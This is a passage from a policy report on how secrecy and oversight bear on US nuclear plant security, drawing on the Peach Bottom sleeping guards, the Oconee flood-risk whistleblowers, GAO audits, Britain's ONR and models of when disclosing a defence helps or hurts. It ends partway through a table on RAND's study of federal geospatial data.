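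NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), an internal review, was less critical. Staff had respected the man's request not to be contacted, and the reviewers doubted that further questions would have exposed the problem. Their doubt has some support, because guards on the team denied knowing about inattentive colleagues even after the video appeared. But the letter's author had predicted such denials and had suggested cameras for that reason. Klein (2008), in *Statement of NRC Chairman Dale E. Klein at Peach Bottom*, admitted, "The NRC missed it. The plant missed it."

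Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract at Peach Bottom, and the NRC placed the plant under enhanced oversight, with more inspections. In September 2007 the agency reminded all reactor licensees of its rules on attentiveness, and its inspectors began unannounced visits to guard posts across the country, including at weekends, as NRC (2007) told Senator Arlen Specter. The agency took account of a panel's recommendations on the case when it revised its directive, *Management of Allegations* (2010). POGO had called the interim version a step in the right direction, but wanted the NRC to refer as few allegations to licensees as possible.

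According to the NRC, the inspection team concluded that the sleeping had not "significantly degraded" the plant's security. Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion, because it depends on how quickly the guards in the ready room had to respond, and the security plan that specifies their response is secret.

### Flood risk at Oconee

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors downstream from the 385-foot Jocassee Dam. An NRC study, with agency engineer Richard Perkins as lead author, examined how dam failures might affect nuclear plants. The NRC removed large parts from the public version to protect infrastructure that could become a target, according to Claims Journal's *Regulators Warn of Flood Risk at South Carolina Nuclear Plant* (2012).

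Truthout's *Whistleblower Nuclear Regulators Suppress Facts Break Law* reported that in September 2012 Perkins complained to the Inspector General about "Concealment of Significant Nuclear Safety Information". Four days later his colleague Larry Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane. In the NRC's *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station Could Lead to Fukushima*, he estimated that the risk of a core meltdown at Oconee was ten times that at similar American plants. He also wanted the Inspector General to investigate whether the agency was misusing the label "Security-Related Information", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*.

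In HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*, an NRC spokesman replied that the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, the federal energy regulator and the Army Corps of Engineers. The security concern had some basis, since courts have let other agencies withhold dam flood maps. But a dam can also fail without an attack, and people near the plant have good reason to ask whether its flood wall is high enough. Duke said that Oconee was safe and that the company had taken steps to reduce the risk.

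About a year later the NRC gave a copy of Criscione's letter to PEER, an advocacy group for public employees. This suggests that at least part of the letter had not needed protection, or no longer did.

Criscione also took his concerns to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees. The office had the NRC investigate. According to the office's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), the NRC found that it had acted properly and that Oconee's flood barrier was adequate. Criscione and other experts still disagreed. The acting Special Counsel encouraged the NRC to consider their comments carefully, particularly those on the barrier's height.

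The NRC therefore largely judged its own conduct. The Special Counsel's office questioned the agency about its changed view of how high the barrier should be, but did not conduct an engineering study. The office's published summary covers flood protection and does not resolve whether the NRC had misused the label. The dispute later reached an NRC licensing board, where opponents of extending Oconee's licences argued that Duke's environmental report had not addressed the risk that the dam would fail and cause a meltdown.

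### What a whistleblower may disclose

The Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers to punish workers for reporting safety concerns to the company or the NRC, or for testifying to Congress. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. The NRC can also penalize the employer.

The Labor Department and the NRC can reach different conclusions about the same firing. Wackenhut fired a guard at Indian Point in June 2000, and he claimed this was partly for complaining about excessive overtime. A Labor Department official found that retaliation had played a part. Wackenhut appealed, then settled with the guard before a judge decided the case. The NRC concluded in its *Office of Investigations Report No. 1-2001-015* (2002) that the company had fired him for refusing to work mandatory overtime,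 not for complaining about it. That distinction is hard to draw when a guard refuses a shift because he is too tired to work it safely.

The law protects people who report a weakness, but it does not let them publish Safeguards Information. If the NRC dismisses a guard's report, the guard can still go to the Inspector General or Congress, but showing the evidence to a journalist could be a crime. The Peach Bottom video mostly avoided this problem because viewers could understand it without learning much about the plant's defences. A guard who found a flaw in the response plan itself could not publish equally persuasive evidence without risking prosecution.

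Federal employees such as Perkins and Criscione have somewhat broader protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover disclosures to the public, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation does not count as such a law. An NRC engineer who published "Security-Related Information" could therefore have a reasonable defence, because no statute defines that label. Publishing Safeguards Information, which has its own statute, would be much riskier. Criscione also sent his letter to congressional staff under a 1912 law that protects federal employees' right to inform Congress.

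Critics outside the industry can face similar risks. In September 2003 POGO wrote to the NRC to criticise the mock attacks at Indian Point. According to POGO, the NRC threatened it with civil and criminal sanctions if it published the letter, and at first refused to say which passages were sensitive. After POGO hired lawyers, the NRC identified the passages and POGO published a revised version. The NRC may have had a legitimate concern about some details, but POGO could not remove them without knowing which they were.

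### Whether publicity led to corrections

In most of these cases, people inside the system had raised the problem before the public heard about it. Inspections had missed or underrated everyday conditions such as fatigue, sleeping on duty and fear of retaliation, which guards can hide during an official visit. At Oconee, however, the NRC already knew about the flood hazard, and the dispute was over how serious it was, how quickly the agency should act and how much it should publish.

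The evidence that publicity caused a correction is strongest for Peach Bottom. The NRC had dismissed a detailed private complaint, but acted within hours when a reporter called with a vague one. The prospect of a broadcast must have mattered, although the video also made the claim more credible. The effect spread to other plants, and according to POGO, one licensee told staff to watch for inattentive guards "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". At Indian Point, the leak prompted a special inspection, but Entergy had begun many of its improvements earlier. At Oconee, the NRC had started a formal study of dam failures before the engineers went public, so it is difficult to say how much difference the engineers made.

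Public cases also give a distorted picture of how well private reporting works. If a guard reports a problem and the company fixes it, the public may never hear about it. An NRC manager told the Inspector General that licensees themselves had sometimes confirmed reports of inattentive guards. People outside the agency cannot easily compare how often such reporting succeeds with how often it fails.

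Recent public cases involving guards are hard to find. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counted 11 completed NRC investigations between October 2025 and March 2026, and none was listed as being about plant guards. This is weak evidence that there are no problems, because the office mainly investigates the agency's own staff and programmes, while guards' complaints normally go through the separate system that failed at Peach Bottom. The NRC last revised the directive for that system in January 2024. It has been cutting back its security inspections since July 2026, so it will probably depend more on guards who are willing to report problems.

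## Cleared intermediaries as substitutes for public scrutiny

A cleared intermediary is a person or body with access to secret information who judges, on behalf of people without it, whether protection is adequate. For example, a guard who finds a flaw in a secret response plan cannot show it to the public, but can take it to an intermediary with a right to read the plan. The intermediary studies the secret evidence and publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. Residents still cannot check the evidence, so the arrangement helps them only if they have more reason to trust the intermediary than to trust the NRC or the plant's owner.

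The National Academies committee on fuel pools did this job once, for a single study. Other intermediaries are permanent:

| Intermediary | Access | Powers | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | The NRC may not withhold Safeguards Information from the responsible committees | Hold hearings, demand documents, change laws and budgets | Separate from the NRC, though members may have strong views on nuclear power | Members can speak freely in Congress, but their chamber can punish them for revealing secrets |
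| GAO | Secret documents, plants and officials | Recommend changes, but not order them | Works for Congress | Publishes a version without protected details |
| NRC Inspector General | The agency's records and staff | Audit, investigate and recommend | Works inside the NRC, but the President appoints the head | Publishes reports without protected details |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Safety studies and licence applications | Advise the commissioners | The commissioners appoint its members | Publishes its advice, but can close meetings on protected material |
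| State governors | Safeguards Information, if they need to know it | Send state police or the National Guard, but not change NRC rules | Answer to voters, but may value a plant's jobs and taxes | Can voice concern, but not reveal protected details |

The NRC controls some of this access itself. The NRC's *Relief From Fingerprinting and Criminal History Records Check* (2006) exempts governors and members of Congress from these checks only once the commission has approved them to see the information. It exempts congressional aides and GAO auditors only if they were fingerprinted for an earlier government check.

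The advisory committee is the least useful of the five for judging guards because it deals mainly with reactor safety. The 2025 executive order that led to the NRC's current rulemaking also required the agency to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum.

The Inspector General has the closest view of the agency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General says its auditors discuss a draft with NRC managers and print the agency's formal comments in full. If the two sides cannot agree on a remedy, the office can refer the dispute to the NRC's chairman, who heads the agency under review. The office also examines many subjects besides security. Between April and September 2025 it issued nine audits and evaluations of the NRC, on subjects including emergency generators, staff awards and telework. None was specifically about guards or mock attacks, although the office investigated unauthorised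 drones at licensees' sites.

Members of Congress have the most power but little time to read inspection reports, so they often ask GAO to read them. Two GAO audits, published in 2003 and 2006, give the fullest public account of how the NRC oversaw plant security.

### The 2003 audit of inspections

Representatives John Dingell and Edward Markey asked GAO to review the NRC's inspection programme. GAO's auditors read the 80 mock attack reports as well as 49 inspection reports with more serious findings, visited three plants and compared the NRC's exercises with those at the Energy Department's nuclear sites.

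An NRC official told GAO that plants had used more guards than their security plans specified in 52 of the first 55 exercises, by an average of 80 per cent. The written reports mentioned added guards in only 11 cases, so an auditor who read the files without questioning the staff would have missed how common the practice was.

The exercises had other weaknesses. The mock attackers were off-duty guards and plant managers with no training in terrorist tactics. They usually carried rubber guns, so plant employees had to judge who had been shot. The Energy Department's rules called for an exercise at every site each year, far more often than the NRC held them. The NRC aimed to send its report within 45 days but missed this target in 46 of 76 cases. On average, the deadline for permanently correcting a problem fell nearly five months after the exercise.

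The NRC also had no routine way of comparing plants. Its headquarters received a full security inspection report only if the licensee challenged the findings, so nobody was well placed to notice when the same fault appeared in several regions. The agency had suspended its regular inspections after September 2001 and was relying partly on the plants' own quarterly assessments. From the start of 2001 to mid-2003, none of the 104 plants reported a security problem in these assessments.

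The NRC dismissed GAO's examples, such as the sleeping guard, as anecdotal. It defended its use of non-cited violations as a way to encourage licensees to find and fix their own problems. GAO replied that NRC inspectors, not the licensees, had found the problems in the cases it cited. This was a good answer, and readers could judge it without seeing protected information.

Much of what GAO criticised changed. GAO recorded in its later follow-up that the more frequent exercises introduced in November 2004 used laser equipment and a trained attacking force, and limited the defenders to the number of guards in the security plan. Seven of the first nine reports under the new programme were on time or no more than four days late. It is hard to say how much the audit contributed, because the NRC was already redesigning the exercises when GAO wrote its report.

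### The 2006 audit of the design basis threat

The second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), examined how the NRC had revised the threat in 2003. Auditors compared the old threat with three later versions: the draft that NRC staff sent to the industry and others in January 2003, the staff's final recommendation that April, and the version the commissioners approved. They also read the industry's written comments and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted, so they could trace individual changes that the public could not see.

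The Nuclear Energy Institute thought the vehicle bomb in the January draft was improbably large and argued that some sites lacked the land to keep one far enough away. The staff then reduced it to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also complained that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff removed several of the weapons the institute had objected to.

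NRC officials told GAO that these changes came from further analysis, not from the industry's objections. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence, and noted that the staff had made the changes "even though the intelligence information had not changed". This evidence suggests industry influence but does not prove it. The staff rejected some of the industry's objections, including one to including a violent insider among the threats, and the number of attackers stayed as the staff had recommended.

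The commissioners then removed two more weapons. The industry had objected to one of them, which NRC staff described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners gave no reason in their decision, but in their written votes one considered the weapons typical of an "enemy of the United States", against which plants do not have to defend. Another wanted staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face them. GAO accepted that commissioners had to make such judgements but thought they needed explicit criteria.

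GAO also examined the plants' defences, taking its own security specialists to four sites. They found no failure to meet the NRC's rules but suggested improvements. In one guard post, for example, curtains put up against the sun blocked the view.

At another site, GAO watched an NRC mock attack inspection in which attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. They reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had already "killed" the attackers by then. GAO judged the site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". The licensee spent another $37 million on security over the next six months and performed adequately in a second inspection. The NRC's totals for the period recorded no loss of a complete target set, so nobody could have learned of this episode from them.

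In the NRC's reply, Luis Reyes rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners. He said the agency had consulted the industry while still analysing the threat because it wanted to act quickly after September 2001, and that it had since gone back to finishing its proposals before consulting the industry. GAO still wanted a separate office to handle the industry's comments, and pointed out that the commissioners had used different criteria when voting.

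The NRC received the public draft in February 2006 and asked GAO to remove Safeguards Information from it. GAO did so and released the report on 4 April, about eight weeks later, much faster than the Academies had managed with their fuel pool study. Wells presented GAO's findings that day to the House subcommittee that had requested them (*Nuclear Power*, 2006). POGO's director told the same hearing that the report confirmed what had alarmed her group for three years (Brian, *Testimony of POGO’s Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). POGO could not have proved its suspicions about industry influence from public documents.

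GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had arranged for its threat analysts to give managers an initial assessment before dealing with outside comments, and for other staff to evaluate those comments first. That largely met the first recommendation. GAO cited the 2007 rule on the design basis threat as meeting the recommendation on explicit criteria. The rule clarified that the exemption for enemies of the United States concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. But GAO's verdict was generous, because the NRC had refused to include the criteria that GAO wanted for private guards.

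### What Britain publishes about named sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps security plans secret too, but it tells the public more about individual sites. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) lists every licensed site under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention, and sometimes specifies the kind of security involved. ONR raised Springfields, a fuel factory, to enhanced attention for cyber security. It returned the much larger Sellafield site to routine attention for physical security after a demanding exercise, but kept it at significantly enhanced attention for cyber security. An American resident can find out only that a plant has a security finding above the lowest level, not what the finding concerns.

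ONR also publishes some inspection records. *Sellafield inspection ID 53814* (ONR, 2026) covers compliance with one section of the site's security plan and reports no significant matter needing immediate attention. ONR also prepares a report on Sellafield for a local stakeholder group every six months, and inspectors usually attend the group's meetings (ONR, 2026).

This openness has limits. The 2025 annual report gives an 8 per cent rise in security incident reports in one passage and a 39 per cent fall in another, and readers cannot tell which is right. Warnings also did not lead to quick repairs at Sellafield. According to Salisbury CND's *The nuclear industry is weak on cyber security*, ONR inspections had repeatedly flagged the site before its operator pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over gaps in cyber security between 2019 and 2023. In October 2026 ONR called the whole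 sector "safe and secure" but found its cyber security less mature than expected, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

ONR is also the regulator, so when it calls a site secure it is partly judging its own work. It has also moved closer to the government's plans for nuclear power. In August 2026 its sponsorship moved from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department (ONR (2026)), which is responsible for expanding nuclear power. In November it joined industry leaders in answering the Chancellor's call to tackle "excessive risk aversion" (nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026)). Neither event shows that ONR has softened a security judgement. The British example is good evidence that a regulator can publish more about named sites, but ONR does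 not provide the outside check that GAO did.

### When an intermediary's word carries weight

A favourable report on a plant is informative only if the intermediary would probably have objected to a weak defence. To object, the intermediary has to see the relevant evidence, recognise the weakness, be willing to report it and be free to tell the public.

The chances of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident thinks a plant's defences are as likely to be inadequate as adequate, and that the reviewer never criticises adequate ones. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the reviewer will expose an inadequate defence only 41 per cent of the time, and a favourable report should raise the resident's confidence from 50 to 63 per cent. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, it should rise to 84 per cent. If any step is certain to fail,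 the report should not change the resident's confidence, which is why a skilled and honest reviewer without access is of little help.

GAO came close to full access in 2006. The NRC had blacked out other agencies' classified information in some documents, and all but one of the agencies the NRC asked let GAO read the passages it wanted. The Academies committee, which lacked such access, was right not to judge the guards.

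GAO's security specialists could see problems in a guard post that an accountant might have missed. Most governors and members of Congress lack this technical skill and have to rely on specialists.

Of these intermediaries, GAO is the most independent of the parties it inspects, since it answers to Congress and neither regulates nor guards plants. The Inspector General was independent enough to criticise the NRC severely over the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom, but cannot force the agency to accept a recommendation. The NRC's commissioners choose the members of the advisory committee that reviews their work.

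GAO can publish its disagreements with the NRC more fully than governors can. In 2006, GAO printed the NRC's objections and explained why it was not persuaded. New Jersey and Illinois obtained the draft details of the design basis threat, but if they had thought the assumed number of attackers was too low, they could not have told residents the number.

Someone also has to check that a weakness has been corrected and stays corrected. GAO marked all ten recommendations from the two audits as implemented, although the NRC had met two of them only in part. One was the recommendation on criteria. Under the other, inspectors were to verify that every security violation had been corrected, but they then checked only a sample. Some of the later improvements may not last. GAO had wanted attackers in exercises to use their full permitted capabilities, but the scoring system under consideration in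 2026 would restrict those capabilities.

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions at first may gradually come to share the agency's view. Reviewers depend on the agency's officials for briefings and can discuss the secret evidence with them, but not with the agency's critics. Many people with the right expertise have also worked for the agency or the industry. GAO's generous verdict on the missing criteria is consistent with this worry, although its two critical audits are evidence against it. Outsiders cannot tell from the published conclusion whether a reviewer who agrees with the agency was persuaded by good evidence or by long acquaintance.

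Choosing reviewers with different loyalties reduces this problem. The Academies did so when they picked reviewers for their public report, and the citizens' group in the Catawba case had its own expert. If a known critic of the agency sees the evidence and then calls a plant's defences adequate, residents have a much better reason to believe it.

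## When hiding a defence helps and when it hurts

Although GAO could read the NRC's secret files, it had to leave some of what it learned out of its published reports. Such omissions make an attack harder to plan, but they also hide the defence from people who might notice a mistake in it. Whether they make a plant safer depends on which effect is larger.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have faced a version of this problem. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a military cipher. A cipher combines a general method of scrambling messages with a key, a short secret that the correspondents can change whenever they like. Kerckhoffs required that the method "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the English translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Cryptographers now call this requirement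 Kerckhoffs's principle. It means that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Enemies eventually learn a secret method through mistakes, spying, capture or taking a device apart, as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains. An army that loses a key can choose another, but one that depends on a secret method has to replace the whole system.

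Secrecy is more valuable for a nuclear plant than for a cipher, for two reasons. First, the licensee can quickly change a few secrets after a leak, such as passwords and patrol times, much as a cipher's user can change a key, but moving walls, guard towers and pumps could take months or be impossible. Second, a codebreaker can make millions of guesses in private, while an armed group that tries to cross a plant's fence may not get a second chance.

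Part of Kerckhoffs's warning still applies, because guards, managers, engineers and police all read security plans, and any of them could leak a copy, perhaps without the licensee finding out. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, similarly argued that computer security differs in kind from physical security, because people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them.

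The design basis threat already assumes that attackers know enough about the site to find their targets and may have an insider's help. Secrecy gives a plant an extra margin of safety if it could defeat such attackers anyway. But if the plant can win only while its plan stays secret, its defence is weaker than the NRC's standard implies.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to explain in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) why soldiers usually favour secrecy and many computer experts oppose it. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but is much less useful against the next one if the first survives and tells his friends. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time and how much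 they tell each other.

Defenders can recover some of the advantage of secrecy by digging new pits between attacks. Some defences also stay hidden longer than others. A trespasser who falls into a pit knows where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera may not notice it.

Secrecy often protects computer systems poorly because attackers can probe them repeatedly. Swire reported that hackers attacked the US military's systems more than 10,000 times a month. Hackers could also buy several copies of a program, ruin a few while experimenting, and post what worked. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, summarised the model as saying that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. Armed assaults on nuclear plants are rare and demand a great deal from the attackers, so a plant's hidden defences are much closer to the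 first pit.

The model also covers what defenders gain from openness. Outsiders may find flaws or suggest better designs, and publicity may make an owner act on them. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, combined the effects on both sides into four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that are already easy to find | Open source: software that many outsiders test and improve |
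| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: the movements of ships in wartime | Information sharing: a warning about a flaw that many organisations must fix |

Swire put military defences in the bottom left cell because commanders know who is on their side and can order them to make changes. Commanders can therefore tell the people who must fix a weakness without publishing it. The NRC is in a similar position because it knows all its licensees and can give them orders.

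But a licensee is also a company that has to pay for the changes. Shapiro and Siegel (2010) argue in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* that a plant's owner would bear only part of the damage from a successful attack, so it has reason to spend less on protection than society would want. Publicity can push it to spend more. They credit GAO's reports on nuclear security with a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. On this view, some information about plants belongs in the bottom right cell, where disclosure has both a large benefit and a large risk.

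Outsiders can also find mistakes that officials have missed. Shapiro and Siegel describe a study of the fingerprint system that screens visitors to the United States. Two researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could evade the system by making his prints less clear. They proposed taking more fingerprints from people with poor prints, which would improve the system's performance even if terrorists knew how it worked. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known to ask a cleared expert about it.

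The model is more useful for identifying the right questions than for settling close cases. In *Swire on Disclosure*, a mostly admiring review, Shostack (2004) pointed out that the model ranks effects only as high or low. Swire agreed in a comment on Shostack's blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

### Reveal, conceal or stay vague

Publishing a defence can also change which target an attacker chooses, or whether he attacks at all. Economists and engineers study these choices with game theory, a method for working out what each side should do when it expects the other to respond sensibly.

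In some of these models, openness helps the defender. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) considers a defender who divides resources among several locations without knowing which one the attacker prefers. The attacker sees the defences and then chooses a target. Strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so the defender can steer the attacker towards places where an attack would do less harm. This works only if the attacker can see the defences, so the defender does better by making them public.

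Openness about defences can hurt a defender that has misjudged what attackers want. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that in that case a government that moves first and shows its defences may spend too much on its most valuable targets or leave lesser ones unprotected.

The case for concealment is stronger when the defender knows about a weakness that the attacker does not. In Powell's (2007) model, from *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, the defender spends first and the attacker then decides where to strike. Extra spending on a weak site protects it, but may also reveal the weakness to the attacker. Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, describes the setting as two sites, where only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is.

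Powell argues that a defender should generally spend as though a weakness did not exist, so that its spending does not reveal the weakness. But if an extra dollar buys more protection at the weak site than at a strong one, fixing the weakness may be worth the risk of revealing it. A licensee that can close a serious gap cheaply may therefore do better to close it, even if outsiders can see the work.

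Zhuang and Bier have compared disclosure, secrecy and deception in several models, and *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews the reasons for choosing each. Their earlier work found that honest disclosure is at least as good as secrecy when both sides know each other's costs and values. Secrecy can be better when the attacker is unsure how strong the defender is.

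*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) shows how in a numerical example. The attacker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender is weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. The target is worth 20 units to the attacker, so he can expect to gain about 6.7 units from attacking a weak defender and 4 from attacking a strong one, before subtracting the cost of the attack.

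If the attack costs the attacker 2 units, he attacks whatever the defender says, and if it costs 8 he never attacks, so secrecy is useless in both cases. At a cost of 6, the attack is worthwhile only against a weak defender. The strong defender keeps quiet about its defences, and the weak one does the same a third of the time. Silence could therefore come from either, and the attacker responds to it by holding back 15 per cent of the time. Secrecy helps the weak defender here because the attacker was already close to giving up.

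How long secrecy or deception helps the defender depends on what the attacker can find out later. If the attacker sees each period's defences after that period ends, the benefit can last only one period. That is a problem for a plant whose walls stay in the same place for decades.

A defender can also be deliberately vague. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Cyber Deterrence*, studied a defender who can retaliate against a cyber attack but cannot be sure who carried it out. They found that defenders can deter an attacker by sending unclear signals about their ability to retaliate, though in one outcome the defender gains by drawing more attacks. Plant guards do not retaliate, so the result is only suggestive for nuclear security. The NRC's published description of the design basis threat, which gives no numbers, is similarly vague.

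All these models assume an attacker who weighs losses against gains, which may be a poor description of people who are willing to die. The model by Zhuang and colleagues also assumes that the strength of a defence depends only on how the defender invests. It therefore omits the main security argument for openness, which is that outsiders can improve a defence by finding mistakes in it.

### A worked comparison

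Suppose that withholding a fact about a plant cuts an attacker's chance of success by *d*. Withholding it also adds *f* to the probability that a flaw in the defence stays uncorrected, because fewer people can find the flaw or press the licensee to fix it. If the flaw raises the attacker's chance of success by *u*, this second effect adds *f* × *u* to that chance on average. Withholding the fact therefore lowers the risk only if *d* is greater than *f* × *u*.

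The following numbers are made up for illustration. In each row, the attacker would have a 30 per cent chance of success if the fact were public.

| Case | *d* (percentage points) | *f* | *u* (percentage points) | *f* × *u* (percentage points) | Attacker's chance if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 29% |
| Secrecy delays more repairs | 5 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 31% |
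| Attackers already know most of it | 1 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 33% |
| The flaw is more serious | 5 | 20% | 40 | 8 | 33% |
| The fact is especially useful to attackers | 15 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 19% |

In the starting case, withholding helps slightly. It hurts when *f* rises above 25 per cent or *d* falls below 4 points. Small changes in uncertain numbers can therefore reverse a close decision, but a fact that is very useful to attackers is worth hiding under a wide range of assumptions.

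The calculation leaves out how often people attack. Secrecy could also hide a strong defence that would have deterred someone, and in the starting case about 3.4 per cent more attempts would cancel the benefit of secrecy. Publishing a weak plant's problems, however, could attract attackers.

Officials may also give the two sides of the comparison unequal weight. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, all former students of one training centre. Fifty-three per cent thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it, and 40 per cent gave this possibility a lot of weight. Most also gave at least some weight to the chance that independent analysis would reduce the weakness. But an official who withholds a fact is unlikely to be blamed for a flaw that nobody found. Companies have a further motive for secrecy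 because it can protect them from competitors as well as attackers. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* develops this distinction.

### Five facts about a plant

Guard positions are the clearest case for secrecy. Knowing them would help an attacker plan a route, and the licensee cannot easily move a fortified post after a leak. The public also has less need to know where guards are posted than whether they stay awake on duty. Publishing the plan might lead an outside engineer to suggest a better layout, but the NRC can get most of that benefit by showing it to a few experts with security clearances. Posts visible from a public road are an exception, because leaving them out of public documents protects very little.

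The number of attackers in the design basis threat is a harder case. A group that learned it would know how many people every reactor must be ready for, and could try to bring more. But if the number is too low, every reactor is affected, and outsiders can't directly challenge the mistake, so both *d* and *f* × *u* could be large.

Publishing the number might discourage attackers if it is high and encourage them if it is low, so deterrence does not settle whether to publish it. If the NRC published the number only when it was high, silence would reveal that it was low. Always keeping the number secret avoids this, much as Powell's defender avoids revealing a weak site. The NRC could still publish how it chooses the number, as Commissioner Jaczko proposed in 2007.

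Knowing about an uncorrected weakness is very useful to an attacker. The licensee and the NRC already know about it, though they may need public pressure to fix it. Secrecy is therefore sensible during a prompt repair. The case for secrecy is weaker if the licensee delays and attackers can see the problem for themselves. American power companies, for example, long kept no spares for large transformers that could take months to replace. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the companies began to take the problem seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to it. Nuclear plants have a stricter regulator, which should make *f* smaller, but only if the NRC enforces its deadlines.

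A description of a security weakness is much less useful to an attacker once the licensee has corrected the weakness. Releasing it can help other plants learn what to look for and let residents see that the repair took place. The main reasons to keep withholding it are that another plant may have the same fault and that an attacker could combine the description with other available information (the mosaic argument). These reasons justify a check before release, but not keeping every corrected weakness secret indefinitely.

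An attacker could learn from a plant's pass or fail record which plant to choose, but very little about how to defeat it. Publishing every record might therefore move an attack from a strong plant to a weak one without preventing it. However, a failure that the licensee has since corrected is a poor guide to the plant's present strength, and publishing it would give the licensee a reason to avoid another. The case for publishing these records after a successful retest is fairly strong. The NRC would need to publish them for all plants on the same schedule, because if it published only the passes, readers could infer that the missing plants had failed.

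### What delayed release changes

Delaying publication can keep most of the benefit of secrecy while removing some of its harm. In the second row of the table, withholding the finding raises the attacker's chance from 30 to 31 per cent because secrecy delays so many repairs. Suppose *f* falls from 30 to 10 per cent because the licensee knows that the NRC will publish the finding later. The attacker's chance while the finding is still secret then falls to 27 per cent.

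If the NRC publishes a security finding only after the repair, a licensee can avoid embarrassment by never finishing the work. A fixed publication date puts more pressure on the licensee, but the NRC might then have to reveal a weakness that attackers could still use. As a compromise, the NRC could announce on a fixed date that a finding is still open, without describing it, and publish the details after the repair.

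Software companies use a similar arrangement, called an embargo, to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. These embargoes often fail, according to jericho.blog's *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026). At least a couple of dozen people may see a report at a single company, and some companies publish their own fix before others are ready. A fault at one plant involves fewer organisations, so it should be easier to keep secret for a few months. A fault that many plants share is more like the software case, and the NRC would have to wait for the slowest licensee before publishing or accept some risk to that licensee's plant.

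Delaying publication is much less useful for guard positions, because a ten-year-old map of fortified posts could still help an attacker if the posts have not moved.

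## Evidence on whether published information helps attackers

Withholding a fact about a nuclear plant protects the plant only if the fact would help an attacker and the attacker could not easily get it elsewhere. After September 2001, federal agencies removed documents from public view, including many from the NRC, under time pressure and with little guidance on how to judge either condition. Later research and court cases provide some evidence, but most of it concerns places much easier to attack than a nuclear plant.

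### RAND's study of federal maps and data

*Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the non-profit research organisation RAND, examined whether published geospatial information helps attackers. Geospatial information is anything that identifies where a place is and what is there, including maps, aerial photographs and written descriptions of a site. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the US military and intelligence agencies, sponsored the study.

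Some analysts worked out what attackers would need to know by planning imaginary attacks on American infrastructure, military bases and cultural sites. They found plenty of information for choosing and locating a target, but little about the site's internal layout, current security practices and other details needed to plan the attack itself. Even so, attackers could often adapt by changing their method or target.

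Other analysts searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that published geospatial information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive information. At first glance, 493 of them looked relevant to an attacker.

The two groups then jointly rated each dataset. A "high" rating for usefulness meant that an attacker could not carry out the attack without the information, and a "medium" rating meant that it could help but was not necessary. To judge uniqueness, the analysts looked for the same or similar information in a sample of more than 300 sources outside the federal government. They also considered whether someone could learn it by visiting the site.

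| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
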